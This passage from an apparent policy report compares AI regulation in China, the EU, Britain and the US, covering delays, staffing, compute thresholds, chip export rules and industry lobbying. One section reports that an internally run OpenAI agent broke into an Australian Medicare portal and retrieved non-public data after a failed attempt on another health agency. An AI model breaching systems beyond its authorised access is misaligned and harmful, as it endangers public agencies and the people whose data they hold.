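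Alibaba closed its companion service on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had closed its own two weeks earlier. ByteDance ended the companion feature in Doubao, an app with about 345 million monthly users, and gave people three months to move their data. Some users lost characters they had talked to for years, including imitations of dead relatives.

China's new rules on AI companions were not lenient, even though the country's companion market was worth about 50 billion yuan (€6.4 billion) in 2025 and forecasters expected it to more than double by 2027. Many of the new duties concern loneliness and dependence, which have little to do with political speech. The government also acted before the harm threatened public order, though a survey of more than 8,500 minors had already found signs of dependence on AI in over 20 percent of them.

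Yet the companies' reaction supports another of Zhang's arguments, that companies respond to what they infer from a rule about the leadership's wishes. The largest fine under the rules is 200,000 yuan (about €26,000), a trivial amount for ByteDance. Companies that close popular services when the fine is this small are probably acting on what they think the leadership wants.

Zhang could also reply that the leadership did see a threat to stability. Roeingh notes that observers have linked the rules to China's falling birth rate, and officials might expect it to fall further if young people prefer virtual partners. But if a low birth rate counts as a threat to stability, so could almost any social harm, and Zhang's account could then explain strict rules as easily as lenient ones.

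Her account is more useful for predicting which products the government will spare. A chatbot that acts as a user's girlfriend adds little to China's military or industrial strength. The 2026 rules exclude products for work assistance, education and scientific research unless they involve a sustained emotional relationship, much as the 2023 measures exempt internal use. Even the companion business has partly survived, because ByteDance sent Doubao's users to a sister app, Maoxiang, whose privacy policy says only that it "may" check a user's age.

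### The European dispute over foundation models

The first draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI by use. It proposed banning some uses, such as social scoring, and regulating risky ones, such as deciding who gets credit. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because the model behind it can serve thousands of purposes. The European Parliament therefore pushed for duties on the developers of such "foundation models".

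In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed regulating AI model developers by law, warning that regulation could hold back European AI. They argued in a joint paper that the risk lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications and leave model developers to follow codes of conduct.

Von Thun, in *To Innovate or to Regulate?*, cites reports that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the leading AI start-ups in France and Germany, lobbied their governments heavily for this position. Cédric O, by then an investor in Mistral and an adviser to it, took part in the French lobbying. As digital minister, he had called it "nonsense" to put regulation before innovation. That June, Airbus, Siemens and other large industrial companies had already warned in an open letter that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty".

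The three governments had a reasonable point about applications, since a hospital that uses a model for diagnosis knows more about its patients than the model's developer does. But the hospital cannot retrain a model it rents or find out how the developer tested it. The proposal would therefore have placed the binding duties on businesses that could do little about a fault in the model. It was also a poor way to help Mistral, because it would have exempted OpenAI and Google from those duties too.

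The attempt failed, and the final text kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Von Thun attributes the failure to strong resistance from the European Parliament and civil society groups. After the deal, President Macron warned that Europe would have to re-evaluate the rules if it lost its AI pioneers because of them.

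The Parliament could resist because EU laws of this kind need its consent, so even three of the largest member countries could not rewrite the Act alone. There were also economic reasons to keep the Act. CERRE notes that one of the main reasons for passing it was to harmonise the rules for trade between EU countries. The European Commission, which proposed the Act, argued that people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. European officials could therefore believe that regulation would help Europe compete.

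The leading developers were foreign, which probably also mattered. An American company that wants European customers has to follow the Act, and the market is too large to give up lightly. Much of the cost of compliance therefore falls on companies that no European government is trying to protect. Fear of dependence on American companies may also have made some Europeans more willing to regulate them.

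Since then the EU has relaxed some of its plans for regulating AI and proposed new rules. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, reported that the EU signalled a turn towards deregulation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The EU later postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses. But in September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would require providers of chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships that could make children emotionally dependent. By default, a chatbot could not use what a child had told it in earlier conversations. Roeingh, who wrote while on a training placement at the Commission's AI Office, thinks that until this proposal the EU had protected users of companion chatbots less well than China on several points.

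### Britain's missing bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the British government promised to seek legislation that would place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. It still has not introduced a bill, and an official update on AI policy on 7 September 2026 did not list one.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name was closer to the Trump administration's language, but the institute kept the same powers and continued its voluntary tests of frontier models.

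In the same month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which 62 countries signed, according to GIGA. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. GIGA sees the refusal as part of both countries' shift from leading international discussions of AI safety to putting their own security interests first.

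On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its proposal goes well beyond the 2024 promise, which concerned only a few companies. The committee cannot make ministers introduce a bill. The governing party has a large majority in the House of Commons, so it could probably pass a bill on frontier models if it made one a priority. Slow procedure does not explain why ministers have not proposed a law, though it may delay one once they do.

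Britain has no national AI champion to protect, but it competes with other countries for a share of the foreign AI industry's investment and staff. GIGA describes Britain's policies since leaving the EU as friendly to AI companies for that reason. A minister who wants an American developer to open an office in London may hesitate to regulate it first. Britain also has a smaller market than the EU, so a developer could more easily threaten to launch its products there later.

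### What rivalry explains

The best evidence that rivalry shapes oversight comes from the first half of 2025. After DeepSeek's success and President Trump's return to office, Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, the EU signalled deregulation and China dropped its draft AI law, all within a few months. Three governments with very different political systems were unlikely to move in the same direction at once for purely domestic reasons. But China also moved the other way, launching its own AI safety institute just before the summit.

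Rivalry explains much less about why the EU has binding rules for frontier developers and Britain has none, because neither has a domestic company that matches the American leaders and both fear being left behind. One likely cause is market size. Another is that the EU's law was already well into negotiation when ChatGPT made the race obvious, so legislators only had to add to it, while Britain would have had to start from scratch. Two cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

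China must have political reasons for its controls on content. The controls slow its developers and raise their costs, so a government interested only in outcompeting other countries would have removed them along with the other burdens it dropped in 2023.

Chinese and EU policies came closest to each other on companion chatbots, and rivalry had little to do with it. Protecting children from virtual partners put governments at almost no disadvantage in the race. Rivalry therefore seems to influence which products governments spare from regulation more than how strict they are overall, and they have the most reason to spare the most capable models. The EU's duties for those models are the main exception, but Europe had few such developers of its own to lose. A Chinese law limiting how DeepSeek or Alibaba developed their best models before public release would be a stronger exception.

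## Why a binding rule takes years

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States in regulating frontier developers, but it took more than five years to get from a draft law to the power to fine them. Rivalry explains some of these delays, but much of the time goes into steps that a rule has to pass whether or not anyone fears falling behind. Procedure sets a minimum length for some of these steps. The rest of the delay comes from decisions to wait, which are hard to identify because an official who wants to wait can usually cite a procedure.

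### How a government learns of an incident

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, says that the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but that a review had found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

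OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach on 19 June, Australian time. The prime minister dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was still 18 June in California, but counting from that date to the Australian date of the email overstates the gap by a day.

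The 83 days consist of up to 54 before OpenAI recorded the breach and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Canberra. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period. New York's 72-hour limit would have cut that period to about three days, but only if a breach without patient data counts as a critical safety incident. Even then, the report would have gone to New York. To shorten the first period, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely while they were running. The government could not have relied on its own defences to find the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI accepted that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email.

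The Australian government then took another nine days to inform its senior people. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff saw the message a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard on 19 September, the same day a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute. The agency's head of cybersecurity had been content to wait until the following week.

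A briefing for the minister rated the breach "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications, but the government now thinks the breach strengthens the case for an AI safety law in 2027. The head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

### Eight committees for one draft

Once legislators know of a risk, they have to decide who will write the law. On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft covering research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training, workforce programmes and safety rules for the largest models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go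 to the committee responsible for its subject. The bills assigned to the House Science Committee cleared it that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

Splitting the draft mostly helped the parts that few people opposed. The sponsors introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Two months later, Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers and, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan began to rework the safety bill, possibly without Obernolte. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

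A single committee for AI would avoid some of this. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said where he stands. The existing committees have an argument beyond protecting their territory, because members who write banking law probably know more about how a bank might misuse AI than a new panel would. That argument is weaker for frontier models, because nearly every committee has a claim to oversee the same few companies and none is responsible for the whole problem.

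House rules allow a popular bill to move faster than this. The speaker can set time limits when several committees share a bill, and the majority's leaders decide what reaches the floor, so divided jurisdiction slows a bill most when no leader is pushing for it. In September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

### How a US agency writes a rule

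Congress tends to leave the details of a new statute to an agency, so passing the statute is often only the first step. Most agencies have to write rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, usually through a process called notice and comment. The agency studies the problem, estimates costs and benefits, and drafts a proposal. If the rule is significant, a White House office normally has up to 90 days to review it. The agency then publishes the proposal and accepts public comments, commonly for 60 days. After that it has to answer the important objections, revise the text and send it back to the White House for up to another 90 days. A major rule generally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after the final version is published.

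These periods add up to 300 days, but the whole process usually takes much longer for an important rule. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, and one had taken nearly 14. A second audit, in 2012, found that 58 workplace safety standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had issued since 1981 took more than seven years on average.

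The fixed periods account for only about a fifth of a four-year rulemaking. Some of the remaining time is also procedural, because the agency has to collect evidence and answer objections well enough for the rule to survive in court. How long that takes depends on how many staff the agency has and how much its leaders want the rule.

The best-known account of what these duties have done to agencies is the legal scholar Thomas McGarity's 1992 article on "deossifying" rulemaking. Congress, presidents and courts had each added requirements that were reasonable on their own. McGarity argued that together these requirements had made rulemaking so slow and risky that agencies avoided it and turned to informal guidance or individual cases, an argument known as the ossification thesis. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had described an example two years earlier in *The Struggle for Auto Safety*. After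 courts rejected some of its standards, the US road safety agency relied less on new standards and more on recalls of defective cars.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the thesis on much larger samples. In a 2010 article, they analysed thousands of rules that federal agencies issued between 1983 and 2006. The procedures did not generally seem to keep agencies from issuing rules, and in some cases they were associated with faster rulemaking. In a 2012 article, they studied the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, when the requirements multiplied. They described the evidence for ossification as mixed and relatively weak, because the department still issued many rules, and fairly quickly.

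Their results give good reason to doubt that procedure slows every agency down, but they are less reassuring about a first rule for frontier AI. Most rules in large samples are routine, and no trillion-dollar industry fights them. Researchers can also measure delay only for rules that an agency began, while McGarity was worried partly about the rules that agencies never attempt. The workplace safety standards are probably a closer match for an AI rule, since the agency that writes them faces well-funded opponents and has to meet a demanding legal test.

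The United States has no binding federal safety rule for frontier models because Congress has not yet told any agency to write one, not because of ossification. If Congress passes a law in 2027 and leaves the details to an agency that takes the average four years, the agency will finish the rule in 2031.

### Regulating too early or too late

Even with faster procedures, regulators would still need to know what to put in the rule. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but cannot predict the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. The Carnegie team's "evidence dilemma" applies much the same idea to AI policy.

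AI policy already has examples of both halves of the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and that the technology is hard to control once it is widely used. The law that EU officials drafted in 2021 did not anticipate ChatGPT. By February 2026, US agencies had built so much on Claude that President Trump gave some of them six months to stop using it.

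Gary Marchant and other legal scholars have developed a related idea, the pacing problem, which is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law. A parliament that could legislate in a day would solve the pacing problem but would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know which harms to prevent. Incident reports and access to models would help it decide. Legislators who already know what they want gain little from more information. They need quicker procedures or an agency that already has the power to act.

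Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. A law can follow this advice by including a review date, or a number that an agency may change without a new vote. But a rule that officials can easily tighten is usually easy to weaken too, and companies that have to plan years ahead dislike both kinds of change.

Whether a delay helps depends on what happens during it. The eventual rule may be better if testers spend six months finding out how a model fails, but legislators learn very little while a bill waits for a hearing.

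### The EU AI Act from draft to fines

The EU AI Act is the best case for measuring how long these steps take, because it is the only Western law on frontier models to have gone from proposal to enforcement powers for a bloc of countries.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes an Act that sorts AI by its use |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament votes for duties on developers of foundation models |
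| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine the developers of those models |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

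The EU took about 32 months to agree on the AI Act and then another 32 before it could fine anyone under the part that covers frontier models. Only the first eight months of the second period went into final votes, legal checks, translation and publication. The other 24 were a transition that legislators had written into the Act. The late addition of general-purpose models is often blamed for the delay, but it can explain only part of it, since half the time passed after the agreement. The addition did make the last months of negotiation harder, because France, Germany and Italy opposed it.

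The transition gave companies time to comply and the Commission time to write guidance and recruit staff. In the second year of the transition, the duties for general-purpose models already applied, but the Commission could not yet investigate breaches, order changes or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The law still applied to companies that had not signed, but during that year the Commission could do little more than ask them how they were following it.

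The duties for high-risk uses met a different obstacle, late technical standards. The Act sets out what a high-risk system has to achieve, such as accuracy and robustness, and relies on the standards to spell out how a company can show this. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change became law in late July 2026, days before the first of the duties would have applied.

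Without a standard, companies would have found it harder and more expensive to prove that they complied, so the postponement had some practical justification. But the Act also lets the Commission adopt its own specifications when standards are late. Postponement was easier, and it fit the Commission's promises since early 2025 to reduce regulation. The EU passed the delay in about eight months. A narrow amendment is much simpler than a new law, but the speed suggests that the EU's legislative procedure does not by itself take years.

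### How far models advance during a delay

If some measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months, a delay of *L* months contains *L*/*d* doublings, and the measure grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

One often-used measure comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. It estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Results since 2024 fit a doubling time closer to four months. The table applies both figures to several delays.

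| Delay | Months | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach until OpenAI's email | 2.7 | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Postponement of EU duties for high-risk uses | 16 | 5-fold | 16-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the legislature's vote to taking effect | 18 | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| EU AI Act, from agreement to enforcement powers | 32 | 24-fold | 256-fold |
| Average US rule in the 2009 audit | 48 | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

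The uncertainty about *d* matters a lot for long delays, because over 32 months the two doubling times give answers that differ by a factor of more than ten. Moving faster also limits the growth. If the EU had taken 16 months instead of 32, the growth at a four-month doubling time would have been 16-fold instead of 256-fold.

These numbers are easy to misread. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and an employer could not leave a model to work without supervision if it succeeds half the time. METR also has few tasks long enough to challenge the strongest models, so the most recent estimates are the least certain. Handling tasks 256 times as long also does not make a model 256 times as dangerous, because one doubling might let it complete a cyberattack that it could not finish before, while the next three might add little risk.

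Some rules stay useful as models improve. California's requirement to publish a safety framework does not specify which tests a company should run, so the company can update them without waiting for the legislature. A rule that depends on a technical number becomes outdated much faster.

### Computing thresholds that go out of date

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Legislators wanted a number that a company could check before it finished building the model, and training computation was a reasonable guide to capability in 2023. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

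At that rate, the computation needed would halve four times in the 32 months between the agreement and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. A developer could then match the performance of a 2023 model trained at the threshold with a sixteenth of the computation, or about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is well below the threshold. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, which implies a reduction of between about 5-fold and 84-fold. Training computation also reflects little of what a company gains from newer methods, such as training a small model on the answers of a large one or letting a model compute for longer each time it answers a question.

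The threshold also becomes too broad over time. Very few models exceeded 10²⁵ operations when negotiators chose that number, but the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025, many of them no longer near the frontier. A regulator with a small staff then has to supervise models that raise little concern, while more efficient ones fall outside the presumption.

Legislators foresaw some of this. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. California's technology department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. In both places, officials have to notice that the threshold is out of date and have time to act.

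### Who does the work

The EU's AI Office, which holds the EU's powers over general-purpose models, is small and therefore short of time. It has about 145 employees, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Only one of its six units supervises the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts that unit at 36 people, and other counts from summer 2026 range from 35 to 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 additional people would begin monitoring AI companies, but that number is so close to the others that it may describe the same unit.

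One outside researcher thinks the job needs more than 150 people. The Commission has trouble hiring them because it has fixed pay scales and must compete with the salaries at the companies it supervises. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The director of the whole office filled in while the unit helped prepare the code of practice. The official who took over in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience, but he had spent much of his career on telecommunications policy and had no direct experience in AI safety.

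The unit has broad powers despite its small staff. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the largest fine for a repeated violation in New York.

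Britain's AI Security Institute has the reverse problem. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, or roughly $80 million, and it has said it employs more than 100 technical staff. But it tests models by agreement and cannot order a company to change anything. CAISI has neither the money nor the powers. None of the three could write and enforce detailed rules for frontier developers in 2026 without more people or a new law.

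A shortage of staff can also be a political choice. A government that wanted to supervise AI companies closely could afford the staff, since even 150 officials would cost very little compared with what the EU spends to attract AI investment. Pressure from the United States gives the Commission another reason to go slowly. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, fears that the US government will also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

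Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November, almost four months in, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Questions are a normal first step, and a fine within four months would have been unusually fast for any regulator. But questions require little of the Commission, and a company that expects nothing worse has less reason to change its behaviour.

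### Three years and three days for a chip rule

The US government can impose a binding rule within days when it uses the right law. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export controls, released a rule against renting restricted AI chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. It took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China access to more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centres that already rented out more than that got 90 days to obtain a licence.

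BIS could move this fast because a 2018 law exempted export controls from notice and comment. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which binds companies at once, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

But BIS had known about the loophole for three years. After it restricted chip exports in October 2022, a public comment warned that Chinese users could send their work to computers abroad. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replied that the bureau was "also concerned" and was still considering a regulatory response. The Biden administration tried to close the loophole in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of certain AI models and presumed that some rentals of computing power to Chinese customers would lead to such an export. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce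 it in the meantime. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* pointed out at the time that this reopened the loophole with nothing to replace the rule.

The gap lasted 18 months. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips in that time, and attributes much of this to data centres that served Chinese customers.

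BIS may have waited partly because it doubted its own authority. It had once advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill that would have given it power over such rentals. Yet with the new rule, it said its October 2023 controls had prohibited the practice all along. Either BIS had the power for three years and did not use it, or any doubts were justified and the rule may go beyond what the law allows.

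Disagreement within the government probably contributed to the delay as well. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, although it belongs to Commerce. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue it. The rule was released four days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Work on the 132-page rule must have begun before the resignation, but the scandal may have settled an argument about whether to publish it.

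Because BIS skipped the comment period, some companies had no formal chance to object before the rule disrupted their business. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers headquartered in some friendly countries, including Israel, cannot qualify for one of the rule's two kinds of approved status. Those that do not already have the other kind face immediate disruption.

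BIS can suspend a rule just as quickly. In September 2025 it extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the measure for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The delay was a concession to a rival, and no procedure required it.

Legal doubt and political choice therefore account for almost all of the 37 months between BIS's first statement of concern and its rule. Procedure accounts for a larger share of the EU's 32 months after the agreement, but most of that time was also a matter of choice, a transition period that legislators set for partly good reasons. A federal safety rule for frontier models would take longer than either if Congress required ordinary notice and comment. Congress could shorten the wait by writing the main duties into the statute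 or by letting an agency issue interim rules, as BIS does.

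## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies

AI companies are involved in most of the steps that can delay a rule, from a legislator's first briefing to the last amendment. In 2026 several of them spent more on federal lobbying than ever before, and some of their investors and executives spent far more on elections. The effect of this money is hard to measure because a politician who sides with a company might have done so without the money.

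### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $100 million and would be worth $3 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $900 million and the companies would lose $500 million, so the country as a whole would be better off with the rule. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon for $3. People can also leave the work to others, because they would benefit from the rule whether or not they helped win it.

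In 1971, the economist George Stigler concluded that regulation generally serves the industry it covers. Industries want things that only a government can provide, such as limits on new competitors, and they can offer politicians votes and money in return. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials have to rely on those firms for expertise.

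Stigler had in mind strict rules that keep competitors out, but later scholars also use the term "capture" for rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. A company that persuades a legislator to correct a mistake in a bill has therefore influenced the law without capturing it.

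Olson's example fits AI only partly. The leading developers want different things from the government, and by November 2026 two-thirds of American voters thought AI would do more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. Companies probably have the greatest advantage in decisions that few voters follow, such as the wording of an amendment or the terms of an export licence.

### How companies influence policy

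Companies supply much of the expertise that legislators rely on. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by warning that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. In nine, experts discussed how companies control information, for instance by withholding facts about how a model was trained. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy. The findings are opinions, given before the main fights over state AI laws.

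More recent research suggests that companies do not rely much on written evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. They found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, counting citations in public comments misses any evidence that companies present in private meetings.

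Companies also propose wording for laws. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold above which the strictest duties apply. Changes like these can exempt a particular company without naming it.

Hiring former officials gives a company people who know how a law came about and whom to call about it. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums in 2023, though that could be a coincidence. Mistral's hiring of a former French minister is a clearer case because he took part in its lobbying over the AI Act. One interviewee expected more such moves once governments had AI rules to enforce, since the officials who wrote the rules would be valuable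 to the industry.

Some companies threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. In 2024 OpenAI warned that California's proposed safety law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. That law would have covered any large developer doing business in California, so a company could have avoided it only by giving up its customers there. A threat to build the next office or data centre elsewhere is more credible than a threat to leave the market.

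Executives can also go directly to a president or governor, as Nvidia's chief executive did over chip exports, and donors can spend money for or against candidates.

Federal filings cover only part of this activity. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Adding the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI over the first nine months.

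Older technology companies spend more on lobbying, though on many issues besides AI. Business Standard's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026) reported that Meta spent over $26 million in 2025, Amazon over $17 million and Google over $13 million. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Lobbying filings list the bills a company discussed but usually not what it wanted changed. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that declared spending does not show whether a company got what it wanted.

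### What lawmakers removed from state bills

Drafts of state legislation are better evidence, because they show which provisions were removed and sometimes who asked for the change. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have created a state office for frontier models and let the attorney general sue developers for poor safety practices before any harm occurred.

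That July, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the new office and greatly limit enforcement before harm had occurred. In August lawmakers removed the office and most of the penalties that could apply before harm, although the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous practice. Start-up founders and investors had attacked the bill's criminal penalties for false safety statements, and lawmakers removed those too. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

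OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI argued the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affected national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it focused on the largest models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and would give people a false sense of security. The first objection has some merit, but without the second it would be an odd reason to reject a rule for large models.

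Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, left out the duty to prevent harm and the shutdown requirement. Its publishing and reporting requirements largely followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had set up after he vetoed SB 1047. The bill also lost its audit requirement before the final vote. It is less clear who asked for that change than who asked for the changes to SB 1047. OpenAI wanted California to treat companies that met certain federal or European standards as complying with state law. The final law includes a narrower version, which lets the state accept a federal standard for incident reports. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it, and Newsom signed it in September.

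The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave up on requiring audits, but the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 still banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Trade groups and technology investors lobbied against the bill. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of its text with language from California's SB 53. The final agreement dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, but it kept the legislature's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added a new office to oversee developers.

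Hochul argued that the two states should have a common standard, which would save companies money and might make the law harder to attack in Washington. Her changes therefore do not prove capture. But lawmakers in both states removed duties that could have stopped a release or let outsiders check a company's work, and kept duties to publish and report, which companies can accept more easily. Illinois later enacted an audit requirement, so industry opposition does not always succeed.

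### Nvidia's access to the president

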